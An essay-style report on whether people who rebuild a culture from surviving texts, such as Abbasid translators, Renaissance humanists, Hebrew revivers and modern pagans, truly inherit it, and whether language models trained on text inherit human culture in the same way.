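# Cultures rebuilt from surviving texts, and whether language models inherit in the same way

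## The question and the cases

A culture ordinarily passes from one generation to the next through people who live it. Children pick up a language from their parents, apprentices watch a master work, and worshippers learn a rite by taking part in it. Several times in history, this transmission has broken or the people who lived the culture have been out of reach, and later readers have had mostly writing to work from. They tried to make a medicine, a prose style, a mother tongue or a religion of their own from it.

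Did those readers inherit the culture, or did they only study it? A scholar of Hittite law may know the penalty for stealing a plough without supposing that it applies to her, while an Israeli child learns Hebrew from his father without studying it. The hard cases lie between these. In this report, a *text-based heir* is a person, group or system that receives a culture mainly through its writings, not from people who live it. The term does not imply that the heir has really inherited the culture. A *living chain* is an unbroken line of people who learned a practice from those who practised it. Whether a text-based heir has really inherited a culture depends on what inheritance requires, which might be accurate knowledge, ability, the right kind of link to the forebears, or a sense of being bound by what they valued.

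The question now also applies to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They get nearly everything they have from text, and some writers describe them as continuing human culture. Four older cases provide a comparison.

### The four cases

The Abbasid dynasty came to power in 750 and founded Baghdad in 762. For roughly two centuries from about 750, caliphs, court officials, scholars and rich laypeople paid to have Greek philosophy, science and medicine translated into Arabic, according to Vagelpohl's *The user-friendly Galen* (2018). Wakelnig's *The Graeco-Arabic Translation Movement and the Reception of Greek Philosophy* follows the historian Dimitri Gutas in holding that this would not have happened without the dynasty's rise and the earlier Arab conquests. Readers of Arabic gained most of Aristotle, a great deal of the physician Galen, Euclid, Ptolemy and some Plato, but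 nearly all Greek poetry and drama went untranslated. Some books were credited to the wrong author. An Arabic version of parts of Plotinus, a third-century Platonist, circulated as a *Theology* by Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Greek Sources in Arabic and Islamic Philosophy* dates this version to about 840.

In Italy the forebears were the ancient Romans and, before them, the Greeks. Petrarch (1304–1374), a poet and cleric, recovered letters of Cicero, and historians often date the Italian Renaissance from that find. Poggio Bracciolini (1380–1459), a papal secretary, later searched monastic libraries in Germany, Switzerland and France and brought back Lucretius's poem on the nature of things, lost speeches of Cicero, Quintilian's manual of rhetoric and Vitruvius's treatise on architecture. The republic in which Cicero spoke was gone, and Vitruvius's text had survived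 without the drawings it refers to. The new readers were a small educated elite who hoped to use these texts to form eloquent and virtuous citizens.

Hebrew had dropped out of everyday speech by about the fifth century, though Jews went on praying, studying and writing in it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a lexicographer from the Russian Empire, settled in Jerusalem in 1881 and brought up his son Itamar, born the next year, as the first native speaker of modern times. Jewish settlers who came to Ottoman Palestine in the following decades made Hebrew a language of daily life. They had the Bible, rabbinic literature and the prayer book, but no record of how families had talked at home in Hebrew, and no words for things invented since. Ben-Yehuda coined many of the missing words and put them in a dictionary. Its first volume came out in 1908 and its last in 1958, long after his death. By 2018 Hebrew had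 about five million native speakers.

Modern pagans have the thinnest record to work from. Heathenry, which took shape in Europe in the early twentieth century, is modelled on the pre-Christian religions of the Germanic-speaking peoples of the Iron Age and early Middle Ages. Very few of the surviving sources come from people who practised those religions. The Eddas, the Icelandic collections of myth and verse on which many Heathens rely, were written down in the thirteenth century, some two hundred years after Iceland became Christian. No manual of worship survives. Many Heathens therefore practise *reconstructionism*, rebuilding an old religion from texts, archaeology and comparison. Other modern pagans do the same for other pre-Christian religions of Europe and the Near East.

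Each of the four groups received its culture mainly through writing, but a good deal also came from living teachers, continuing traditions or its members' own upbringing. Christians in Syria had been translating Aristotle's logic into Syriac, a form of Aramaic, since the fourth and fifth centuries, and one of them, the physician Sergius of Resh'ayna (d. 536), had studied under the philosopher Ammonius at Alexandria. Many of Baghdad's translators were their successors. Churchmen and lawyers had never stopped using Latin, and Florence brought in Manuel Chrysoloras of Constantinople to teach Greek, his native language. The revivers of Hebrew had heard it in synagogue all their lives, and they already knew how to talk, scold and joke in Yiddish or another mother tongue. Modern pagans come to the Eddas as adults, with a modern upbringing and often with some idea of what a religion ought to look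 like.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which also enables it to produce text. Its makers first cut a large body of writing into short pieces called tokens. A common word may be a single token and a rare word several. The model consists of adjustable numbers (billions of them in current models) and a fixed procedure that combines them with a sequence of tokens to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

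At the start the numbers are random and the predictions worthless. Training repeats one small step a vast number of times. The program takes a passage, computes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers so that *p* would be slightly higher next time. Training thus lowers the average of −log₂ *p*, which measures surprise in bits. The surprise is one bit if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, three bits if it gave one eighth, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

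Training adjusts a language model's parameters to favour "1815" over "1915" after a mention of the Battle of Waterloo, because this predicts historical prose better. Nobody enters the date by hand. Training also adjusts the parameters to reflect grammar, the conventions of Victorian letters and the usual next step in a proof, wherever these help predict the next token.

Researchers call this first and largest stage *pretraining*. It produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Given the opening of a sermon, it writes more of the sermon. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, reports that its base model has this limitation and that the researchers had to design their tests around it.

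*Post-training* turns such a model into one that answers questions. Developers write or collect example exchanges and continue training the model on them. People or other models then rate alternative replies, and further training makes the highly rated kind more probable. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that gains in capability increasingly come from this stage. Developers can also train a model on a written account of the character they want it to have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, whose preface says that the content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour.

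We can measure how far post-training moves a model from the texts it was trained on. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists how many bits several models trained on old text need to encode each byte (roughly each letter) of prose from before their cutoff dates. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, needed 1.138 bits as a base model and 1.320 after post-training, so it became worse at predicting such prose. The size of the change depends on the post-training recipe. For TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, one recipe barely changed the figure (from 1.235 to 1.227), while another raised it to 1.958.

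This matters for the question of inheritance because a finished chatbot has two sources. One is a huge written record by people who are mostly absent or dead, and the other is the judgements of a much smaller group of living raters about how it should behave. If the chatbot seems to care about honesty, for example, that trait may have come from the record, the raters, or both.

### Why anyone calls them heirs

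The idea of machines as humanity's heirs goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s called future machines our "mind children". It applies more literally to language models, because their pretraining data is almost entirely human writing. Anthropic describes Claude as "having emerged primarily from a vast wealth of human experience", and in the same sentence denies that it is human. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its account of where the training text came from is hard to dispute.

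The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches a similar view by argument. His workshop talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), starts from the claim that generative AI retrieves and recombines existing information by formula. Shalizi adds that human culture is also pretty formulaic, that there is nothing wrong with this, and that formulas are traditional. He concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". The economist Brad DeLong welcomed the talk in *CROSSPOST* (2026) and connected it with his own picture of humanity as a single "anthology" intelligence, which writing has bound together across time and space since about 3000 BC.

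Neither Shalizi nor DeLong has quite shown that a language model is an heir. A prosthesis belongs to its wearer, so one could accept Shalizi's whole argument and conclude that the tradition is still ours, with a new device for carrying it. DeLong's anthology likewise has human contributors and readers, and a model might be only an unusually good index to it.

Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, object that training on such sources leaves out ordinary talk, which makes up the overwhelming majority of the language people produce. Ben-Yehuda faced the same gap when he tried to raise a child in the language of the prayer book, but he could fill it from his experience outside the texts. A base model has no such experience, though it has far more informal writing than he had, because people now type much of what they once would have said.

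### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence for Baghdad is a translator's own record. Hunayn ibn Ishaq (d. 873), a Christian physician at the caliph's court, wrote a letter in 855–6 surveying the Syriac and Arabic translations of Galen that he knew of or had made, and revised it eight years later. Gutas (2018), in *A New “Edition” of Ḥunayn's Risāla*, ranks it among the most important medieval documents in the history of medicine and scholarship. Leonardo's *Review of Hunayn ibn Ishaq on His Galen Translations* quotes a typical entry, on a book about the stages of diseases. A man named Job had already translated the book, and Hunayn owned a Greek copy but lacked the time to work on it. Later he translated it into Syriac, and a colleague, Isa, translated it into Arabic. From entries like this, a historian can reconstruct which languages and people a text passed through. The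 quality of the translations is harder to judge, because Hunayn says he adjusted his Syriac style to suit particular patrons, and Vagelpohl points out that all but a very few of his Syriac versions are lost.

The humanists wrote many letters setting out what they hoped ancient books would do for their readers, and historians can compare those hopes with the readers' later careers. But the letters were often literary compositions written with posterity in mind, and a career can go well or badly for reasons unrelated to what the person read.

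Linguists can trace the vocabulary, sounds and word order of a modern Hebrew sentence to the old texts or to the languages the settlers grew up speaking, without relying on what the revivers believed they were doing. Whether modern Hebrew is still the old language depends on what one means by "the same language", which tracing its sources cannot settle.

Researchers can observe and question modern pagans directly. Fieldworkers attend their rites and record what happens, and surveys collect what practitioners say about their beliefs and where these come from. This work describes modern pagans well, but it does not describe their Iron Age predecessors, whose rites can no longer be observed for comparison. Surveys of small, scattered religions also tend to overrepresent people who like answering surveys.

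The four cases are about human beings, so they are analogies and by themselves prove nothing about machines. Florentines learned to write like Cicero from manuscripts, but this does not make it more likely that a program can, because the Florentines already had a body, a childhood and a working knowledge of Latin. History can still test general claims about writing. For example, one clear case of a practice surviving on paper alone would refute the claim that this never happens, for machines as much as for people. The cases involving the Syriac schools, the Greek tutor and the synagogue don't qualify, because people as well as texts passed on the practice.

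Training experiments can, in principle, remove that obstacle. A *historical language model*, also called a vintage model, is pretrained only on text written before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several, among them TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text. These models learned without a human teacher such as a Syriac schoolmaster. It also matters that they are trained from scratch. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither instructing a modern model to write like the past nor retraining it on old books removes its anachronisms.

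How well a model is isolated from later writing depends on how accurately its texts are dated. *Lüshi-1840* mentions another Chinese model whose makers removed Latin letters and Arabic numerals but did not date their corpus, so it could include later writing. People also chose which old books to print, keep and scan. A base model only continues text, so anyone who wants to converse with a model whose texts end in 1913 has to post-train it first, using examples from present-day people or models.

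## What separates an heir from an imitator

We need to say what inheriting a culture requires before this evidence can settle whether someone has done it. People who argue about inheritance use at least four tests, and they often switch between them without noticing. A would-be heir passes the *content test* if it accurately retains what the forebears knew and said, and the *practice test* if it can do what they did and apply it to new cases. It passes the *lineage test* if it has the right kind of link to them, such as descent, teaching or recognition, and the *commitment test* if it treats what they valued as binding on itself.

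This grouping of four tests is the report's own. The thinkers whose ideas support the tests were mostly working on other subjects, such as human evolution or how to write poems, and probably none of them would accept all four.

### Knowing it and doing it

Books store content well, so the content test looks like the easy one for a text-based heir. It gets support from two students of cultural evolution, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd. Richerson and Boyd, in *Culture Is Essential*, define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they get from "other members of their species", whether by instruction, by copying or by some other social route. Nothing in this favours a father over a manuscript. (Read strictly, "members of their species" leaves no room for a program as either learner or teacher. But the definition belongs to a theory of human evolution, and its wording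 can't settle a question about machines.)

But their definition is wider than the content test, because they also count values, skills and attitudes as information. They describe an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had a confederate bump into some participants and insult them. Each participant then met a 250-pound football player walking down the middle of a narrow hall, under orders not to give way. American northerners stepped aside at six feet, insulted or not. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they hadn't been insulted and at three feet if they had. Nisbett and Cohen attributed the difference to beliefs about honour that southerners learn from one another. Suppose a northern student reads their book and can explain the southern code of honour better than any southerner in that hall. She would pass the content test but would probably still step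 aside at six feet.

Content is also harder to pass on than the definition suggests. In *Defining and explaining culture*, a reply to Richerson and Boyd, Sperber and Claidière (2008) argue that what learners see or hear is generally too little to determine what they end up believing. Learners fill the gaps with what is already in their heads. When cooks take up a foreign stew, for example, their versions drift towards the local cuisine. Sperber and Claidière think cultures stay fairly stable anyway because members of a community tend to fill the gaps in similar ways.

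Heirs who work from texts are at a disadvantage because they fill the gaps differently from their forebears. A Florentine who puzzled over Vitruvius without the drawings had to imagine the buildings himself, and what he imagined wasn't Roman. But a text doesn't drift the way a stew does when each cook learns only from the last. A later reader can go back to the text and find the mistake, while those cooks can seldom do the same.

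The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opened *After Virtue* (1981) by imagining people who have the words of a culture but not its practice. In the passage, which First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes at length, the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Later generations want to revive science but have only fragments, including descriptions of experiments without the theories that made the experiments meaningful.

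They piece the fragments together under the old names of physics, chemistry and biology. Adults argue over the merits of relativity and of phlogiston (a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies released), and children memorise what is left of the periodic table. They use words like "neutrino" in regular and connected ways. But the beliefs that used to govern these words are gone, so when two people disagree about how to apply one, neither can appeal to anything further, and the choice between them looks arbitrary. Malik (2012), in *a book in progress part 18*, explains why this is worse than ordinary ignorance: "nobody understands that they don't understand". MacIntyre adds that a philosopher who analysed their language as it stood would find it orderly, and would need to know its history to see the damage. MacIntyre claims that our moral language is in this condition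 now.

The story is a weaker argument against text-based heirs than it seems. The revivers have lost most of the books as well as the laboratories, so they fail the content test too, and we can't tell how they would have done with a complete library. That depends on how much of science is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that its holders cannot fully put into words. Science is also an odd example to choose, because a reviver who mixes the wrong reagents gets the wrong result, and if she keeps at it she will have reasons to change her mind that don't depend on the lost tradition. Someone who misuses a moral word or performs a sacrifice wrongly gets no correction as direct as this, so MacIntyre's worry is much more convincing for morality and ritual.

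Later in the book, MacIntyre describes what the revivers lack. He argues that a living tradition is an argument that people carry on in institutions over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. A hospital keeps up a tradition of medicine as long as its people keep disputing what good medicine is. By this standard, a physician who can only repeat Galen has not joined his tradition, but one who shows that Galen was wrong, on grounds Galen would have had to take seriously, has joined it. An imitator can produce more of the same but has no basis for deciding when the case is new or the forebears disagreed. MacIntyre did not expect reading alone to produce people who could carry on such an argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he proposed to renew ethics on Aristotle's lines through moral formation in small communities.

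### Belonging and being bound

Under property law, a person can inherit through lineage alone. A son who cannot read may inherit his father's library instead of a scholar who knows every book in it.

Cultures sometimes work this way as well. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, the eve of Passover fell on a Sabbath, and the heads of the court had forgotten whether anyone could slaughter the paschal lamb that day. Hillel, an unknown from Babylonia, argued at length that it was permissible but did not persuade them. They gave way when he told them that he had heard it from Shemaiah and Avtalyon, the foremost teachers of the age. In *About the "Authentic" and the "Spurious"*, the folklorist Heda Jason wants a similar pedigree for folk tales. However well or badly a tale is told, she counts the text as authentic of the first order if its collector can name the person who recorded it and the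 teller, if the teller performed it live for its natural audience, and if the teller reported where he had learned it.

People care about a chain of teachers partly because it provides evidence. Hillel's court had no other way to recover the ruling, so the names of his teachers were the best evidence available. Where the texts survive and people can check them, a chain matters less as evidence, though it may still matter for deciding who is entitled to speak for the dead.

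An heir who works from texts usually lacks the chain of transmission, almost by definition, which leaves descent and recognition. A convert to Judaism has recognition without descent, and modern pagans disagree about whether ancestry should count. When the forebears are gone, only other heirs are left to grant recognition. MacIntyre's revivers, for example, all recognise one another as scientists. Recognition by fellow revivers therefore can't by itself separate heirs from imitators, though a surviving community that includes people who learned the old way can judge better.

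The commitment test owes most to the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that applying a text is part of understanding it, whereas older theorists of interpretation had often treated application as a separate, later step. One of his examples is a judge, who has not fully understood a statute until she can work out what it requires in the case before her. Since the cases keep changing, each generation that understands a text understands it differently. A scholar who knows the Hittite penalty for stealing a plough never has to decide, as a Hittite judge might have, whether a man who took a broken plough and brought it back owes the full penalty.

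Emilio Betti, an Italian historian of law, objected that Gadamer failed to separate what a text meant from what it means for us, and so left no firm way to call a reading wrong. Betti seems right about the Hittite scholar, who plainly understands the law. Much of history depends on people understanding codes they would never obey. But Gadamer's view holds up better as an account of inheriting. It also shows that being bound by a text doesn't mean agreeing with all of it. A judge may distinguish a precedent, and a high enough court may overrule one, but neither can treat it as merely of historical interest.

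T. S. Eliot argued in *Tradition and the Individual Talent* (1919) that tradition "cannot be inherited" and that anyone who wants it "must obtain it by great labour". The labour goes into acquiring a historical sense, a feeling that the whole of European literature from Homer onwards exists at once and that each really new work slightly rearranges the rest. Eliot allowed that some people acquire this sense more easily than others, and wrote that Shakespeare got more essential history out of Plutarch than most men could get from the whole British Museum. Shakespeare read Plutarch in an English translation of a French translation, so he was an heir through texts, at two removes from the original.

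However, someone can work hard without being committed. A forger of Roman inscriptions may work as hard as any poet, but only the fear of being caught constrains him. Eliot also expected the artist to surrender himself continually to something more valuable than himself, which the forger doesn't do.

### If every tradition is invented

All four tests assume that there is something real to inherit, which some historians and anthropologists have doubted. *The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983) collects studies of practices that look ancient but are not. One example is the modern public pageantry of the British monarchy, which dates from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Hobsbawm's introduction defines an *invented tradition* as a set of rule-governed ritual or symbolic practices that instil values by repetition and so imply continuity with a past. He calls this continuity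 "largely factitious".

Hobsbawm contrasted this with custom, which changes while appearing to follow precedent. His example is the courtroom, where the judges' actions are custom and their wigs and robes are invented tradition. He also thought that old practices bound people to specific duties, whereas the new ones were tied to vague values such as "loyalty" and "playing the game", even when gestures such as standing for the national anthem were practically compulsory. When applying the commitment test, it is therefore useful to check whether the supposed heir can name anything in particular that he has to do.

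A movement to revive a tradition shows that the tradition has broken, and he thought such movements could hardly ever preserve a living past and "must become 'invented tradition'". One of his examples is English folk carols, which people stopped creating in the seventeenth century. Middle-class collectors later revived them for churches and women's institutes, and from there they spread to the streets. He concluded that "God Rest Ye Merry, Gentlemen" is new in this sense. If he is right, the Heathens and the revivers of Hebrew were inventing tradition from the start.

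"Tradition, Genuine or Spurious", a 1984 article by the anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin, rejects the common view of a tradition as a bounded thing with a core of old traits that each generation hands to the next. Cultures change all the time, they argued, and people in the present choose which parts of their culture to treat as "traditional" and give them that meaning. Tradition is therefore a process of interpretation that always involves both continuity and discontinuity, and traditions can't be sorted into "genuine" and "spurious". In *Secret, Powerful, and the Stuff of Legends*, Plant compares their theory with Hobsbawm's and finds problems in both. Hobsbawm's distinction depends on historians being able to trace a custom back through time, but the records run out. Handler and Linnekin, he argues, treat traditions as essentially pragmatic acts with merely symbolic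 ties to the past, and they chose two cases, Quebec and Hawaii, that suit their theory unusually well.

Cultural Survival's *Selling Hawaiian Culture* describes how Hawaiian nationalists put together an identity from early descriptions (mostly by foreigners), the writings of nineteenth-century Hawaiians and the accounts of elders. The result does not match any one period. Nationalists also looked for models in country villages such as Keanae, whose people spoke of living on fish and poi (a paste made from taro) but worked for wages and sold taro on the side. *In Search of the Folk Society* (Handler 1983) argues that folklorists in Quebec changed the culture they meant to preserve by giving it new settings and meanings.

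The argument did harm outside the seminar room. A New Zealand newspaper covered an anthropologist's study of Maori oral tradition under the headline "US Expert Says Maori Culture Invented". Linnekin left the University of Hawai'i's anthropology department after disputes over the invention of tradition. Johnson (2008) recounts that some native scholars made accusations against her in those disputes. But assuming that a culture has an unchanging core can also do harm. Plant criticises the Supreme Court of Canada for a 1996 decision that used the moment of European contact to assess an Aboriginal woman's claim to a traditional right to fish. Such a cut-off favours what people were doing on one date over what they have gone on doing since.

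Handler and Linnekin's reply is surely right that everyone who carries on a tradition reworks it, but the past may constrain some reworkings more than others. We can therefore still distinguish inheriting a tradition from inventing one by asking how different a practice would be now if the forebears had done something else. A practice that someone simply made up would be much the same.

Another Hawaiian case shows that this way of drawing the line needs care. Cultural Survival describes a tour company that hired a young Hawaiian to parade at the airport in a red and yellow loincloth and cape, in imitation of the old chiefs' dress. If the chiefs had worn green, he would presumably have worn green, so his costume does depend on the past. It might even be more accurate than a chant that a revivalist has pieced together from three kinds of source. But the costume gives him no rank, and he takes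 it off when his shift ends. The revivalist may be able to compose a new chant for a new occasion, may have learned from an elder, and may feel obliged to get it right. Handler and Linnekin are right to reject the question "Genuine or spurious?", because it allows only one verdict, and the costume could be better than the chant in content but worse in every other respect. Four narrower questions still have answers, though often only answers of degree.

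They could go further and say that our idea of what the forebears did is itself an interpretation, so we have nothing independent to measure the heir against. This is true up to a point, but people can discover that an interpretation of the past is false, which would make little sense if the past were only what we now say it was. Readers of Arabic, for example, took a version of Plotinus for a work by Aristotle, and scholars later found out that it wasn't. *Tradition*, a book published by Equinox, makes the more practical complaint that claiming all traditions are invented does not help anyone to study them.

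### A Latin poet without Romans

A woman who has taught herself Latin from a grammar, a dictionary and the poets might write Latin hexameters about a delayed train, though no Roman will ever read them.

Most of what the content test requires of her can be checked in an afternoon. A hexameter has six feet. Each is a long syllable followed by two shorts or another long, except that the last always has two syllables and the fifth is nearly always long-short-short. The first line of Virgil's *Aeneid*, *Arma virumque cano, Troiae qui primus ab oris*, has two long-short-short feet, two long-long feet, another long-short-short and a final foot of two syllables. Her dictionary marks the long vowels. If she has put a short syllable where the metre needs a long one, any competent reader can show her the mistake.

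The practice test applies to the train, because Virgil had no word for one and she has to stretch his language to describe it. She can compare her phrasing with thousands of surviving lines, but she can't find out how it would have sounded to a Roman. A word that looks dignified in the few places where it survives may have been slang, and she and all her correspondents could go on misusing it for life, much as MacIntyre's revivers misuse "neutrino". Eliot's view is more encouraging. He thought that a new work must be judged by the standards of the past, though not by "the canons of dead critics", and that judging whether it fits in is slow and uncertain, even when the poet is alive and writing in a living language.

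She has to look up whether a vowel is long or short, but some native speakers of Latin had to study this too. Augustine, who was born in Roman Africa and taught rhetoric there, remarked that African ears could not judge the length of a vowel. Africans who wanted to write like Virgil had to learn the lengths at school. If looking them up disqualifies her as an heir, it seems to disqualify those Africans as well.

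She does badly on lineage, at least by Jason's standard, because she has no teacher to name. But whoever wrote her grammar had teachers, who had teachers of their own, in a line of Latin schooling that never quite stopped. The book gives her a link of sorts to that line. She could also seek recognition. An academy in Amsterdam held a competition for new Latin verse from the 1840s until 1978, and the Italian poet Giovanni Pascoli won it thirteen times. The judges were modern scholars who had learned Latin from books and from one another.

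If a modern poet writing in Latin drops her best joke because it doesn't fit the metre, even though none of her friends would have noticed, she is treating a Roman rule as binding. If she follows the rules only as she would follow those of a crossword, it is less clear that she values anything the Romans valued. Either way, she need not accept their views on slavery or animal sacrifice. The Christians who wrote Latin hexameters in late antiquity had already given up animal sacrifice. She can fairly claim to have inherited Roman versification, but hardly Roman religion, however much of it she can describe.

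## Whether writing can carry a practice without a teacher

The Latin poet can manage without a teacher because metre is mostly a set of rules she can look up. Setting a bone or leading a rite also takes judgement and physical skill, and philosophers and physicians have long disagreed about whether anyone can learn those from a book.

### Popper's two libraries

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture he reprinted in *Objective Knowledge*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1968) described two imaginary catastrophes. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools, and everything they have learned about using them, but the libraries survive, and so does "our capacity to learn from them". Popper thinks civilisation may get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he expects no recovery for many millennia.

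Popper was defending what he called the third world, not giving advice on education. This world consists of the contents of theories, problems and arguments, which he distinguished from physical objects and states of mind. On his account, a book belongs to it even if nobody ever reads it, as long as somebody could. He imagines a computer printing tables of logarithms that no one consults, and civilised beings, perhaps from outer space, deciphering them after humanity has died out. He did not work out how the survivors of his first catastrophe would use a textbook to learn a practice such as steelmaking.

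The two cases differ only in whether the libraries survive, so they support the claim that libraries make an enormous difference. They don't show that libraries are enough, because the survivors also keep their capacity to learn from books, and their recovery depends heavily on what that capacity includes. Elsewhere in the lecture, Popper takes subjective knowledge to consist of inborn dispositions to act and their acquired modifications. Reading is an acquired modification, so the catastrophe should remove it along with the skill of running a lathe, but Popper stipulates that it survives. The survivors will also need more than the alphabet. They must know the language of the books, recognise the "cherry red" of hot iron, and be able to tell the machine from the arrow in a diagram.

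Popper could have added a third case, in which the libraries survive but people can no longer learn from them. Bronze Age Crete comes close. Archaeologists have many inscriptions in Linear A, the Minoan script, but nobody can read them. In Popper's sense the inscriptions still contain objective knowledge, as long as someone could in principle decipher them, but no one has learned a Minoan skill from them.

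Popper has a better argument for books in his account of how knowledge grows, which he writes as P₁ → TT → EE → P₂. Someone starts from a problem (P₁), tries a tentative theory (TT), eliminates errors by criticism or experiment (EE) and arrives at a new problem (P₂). If knowledge grows like this, a book can leave out part of a practice as long as it contains enough for a reader to start trying and to notice when she has failed. A smith's manual that omits how hot the blade should be before quenching is still useful to someone who has a few blades to spare for experiments.

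Writing has sometimes carried a small part of a practice without a teacher. In 2015 Freya Harrison and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published tests of an eye salve from *Bald's Leechbook*, an Old English medical manual that survives in a tenth-century copy. The recipe calls for garlic, a second plant of the onion family, wine and ox gall, left to stand for nine nights in a brass vessel. The second plant's Old English name is ambiguous, so the team made one version with onion and another with leek. In laboratory tests, the salve killed *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds and styes. The team made the salve without a living healer to show them how, but a preparation is much less than a healer's craft. They did not learn from the manual which sore eyes to treat or when to stop, and they knew that the salve worked because they had modern microbiology, which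 its first makers lacked.

### What a page leaves out

Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, contains the oldest famous case against relying on books. Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memories and would seem wise without being so. Socrates then compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but don't answer questions, and a reader who asks a text what it means gets only the same words again. A text also reaches people it doesn't suit as easily as those it does, and when they misread it, the author isn't there to defend it. A teacher can choose his pupil and can try another explanation when the first one fails.

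An earlier passage in the dialogue bears more directly on practice. Socrates imagines a man who claims to be a doctor because he knows which treatments heat the body, cool it or make it vomit, though he can't say which patients need them, when, or how much. Phaedrus answers that the man must be mad, and thinks he is a doctor because he picked something up from a book. What the man knows may all be true, and he would pass the content test, but he would fail the practice test.

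When one book leaves a question open, a reader can sometimes find the answer in another. If she is stuck on a sentence of Galen's about a drug, she can look up the drug in another treatise, or find a commentator who was stuck on the same sentence. This fails only when nobody has written down an answer, or when she has made a mistake without noticing and so has no question to look up. Texts can reach the wrong readers, but in the same way they also reach people whom no teacher would have taken on.

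Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an art is lost altogether if nobody practises it for a generation. He reasoned that much of an art is tacit, and that apprentices can learn that part only from a master's example.

Polanyi's best illustration is the bicycle. A rider leaning at an angle θ at speed *v* stays up by steering a curve of radius *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at five metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Cyclists steer more or less like this without knowing the formula, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. MacKenzie (1995), writing about whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, observes that children learn to ride through a demonstration, some encouragement, and a lot of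 practice in which they make mistakes.

Polanyi is right that knowing the formula is not the same as having the skill, but it doesn't follow that the skill needs a teacher. Someone who found a bicycle in a barn, with a note saying that people used to balance on it, could probably teach herself to ride with a few bruises, as the first cyclists had to. Every practice began with someone who had no teacher, so a lost skill can sometimes be recovered if learners can tell when they have made a mistake, as they could with the wrong reagents in MacIntyre's story.

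Polanyi also cited Stradivari's violins, which he said modern makers had failed to reproduce even with chemistry and electronics. An experiment that Claudia Fritz and colleagues published in 2012 weakens this example. In it, 21 experienced violinists wearing dark goggles compared new violins with old Italian ones. Most preferred a new one, and most couldn't tell whether their favourite was old or new. But the makers of the new violins had learned from other makers, so their success isn't evidence that anyone could learn the craft from texts.

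### A quarrel in Cairo

Two eleventh-century physicians argued over this question with their careers at stake. According to Conrad's *Scholarship and social context* (1995), Ibn Butlan, a Christian, arrived in Cairo from Baghdad in November 1049. He soon sent a scientific essay on whether the chick is warmer than the hen to Ali ibn Ridwan, chief physician to the Fatimid caliph, and invited him to comment. Ibn Ridwan answered with abuse, and Ibn Butlan was abusive in return. They wrote ten essays in all, of which five survive. Joseph Schacht and Max Meyerhof published these five in 1937.

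Ibn Butlan had studied in Baghdad under a well-known physician and philosopher, Ibn al-Tayyib. Ibn Ridwan, a baker's son who had worked as an astrologer, taught himself medicine from books and maintained that this was the better way to learn it. When Ibn Butlan argued in one of his replies that oral instruction is superior, he was also implying that Ibn Ridwan, Cairo's chief physician, had never been properly trained.

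Many of his reasons concern bad copies of the kind common in eleventh-century manuscripts. Several Arabic letters differ only in their dots, which scribes often left off. Short vowels usually go unwritten, so a reader with weak grammar may supply the wrong ones. Copyists skipped lines. Translators made mistakes, and those in Baghdad sometimes left Greek words untranslated. These errors are serious in a medical book, and a student who read the text aloud to someone who knew it would avoid most of them. But a better translation and a carefully edited text with all its dots and vowels would remove them too.

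Other reasons for having a teacher would apply even if the edition were perfect. A pupil who doesn't understand his teacher's word can ask for a different one. An editor can add a glossary of technical terms, but the reader must already know some of the words in it, which is Popper's proviso again. Ibn Butlan also argued, according to Purple Motes' *ibn Butlān and ibn Ridwān in vicious intellectual competition*, that it is difficult to dispel the doubts of people who have misinterpreted a book. Someone who reads alone has nobody to correct him early, and Ibn Butlan mocked his opponent for believing that there were seventy-two objections to Hippocrates's saying that life is short and the art is long.

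He also had two reasons of a more metaphysical kind. He thought that a mind takes in knowledge more readily from another mind than from a lifeless thing, and that writing is further from thought than speech is, since written words are signs of spoken ones. Both reasons are weak. The dispute was about whether pupils did just as well from books, and if they did, the lifelessness of paper wouldn't matter.

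Ibn Ridwan thought the teachers were the problem. He complained that medical students had come to depend on summaries, and he sent them back to Hippocrates and Galen. His view has some merit. Ibn Abi Usaibia, in his thirteenth-century *History of Physicians* (English translation 1971), says that the physicians of Alexandria at first read sixteen of Galen's books in full, agreeing on a portion for each day, and later made abridgements to ease the work. An abridgement helps its author's pupils because he knows what he left out. When those pupils teach others, their students may never learn that anything is missing unless one of them reads the original.

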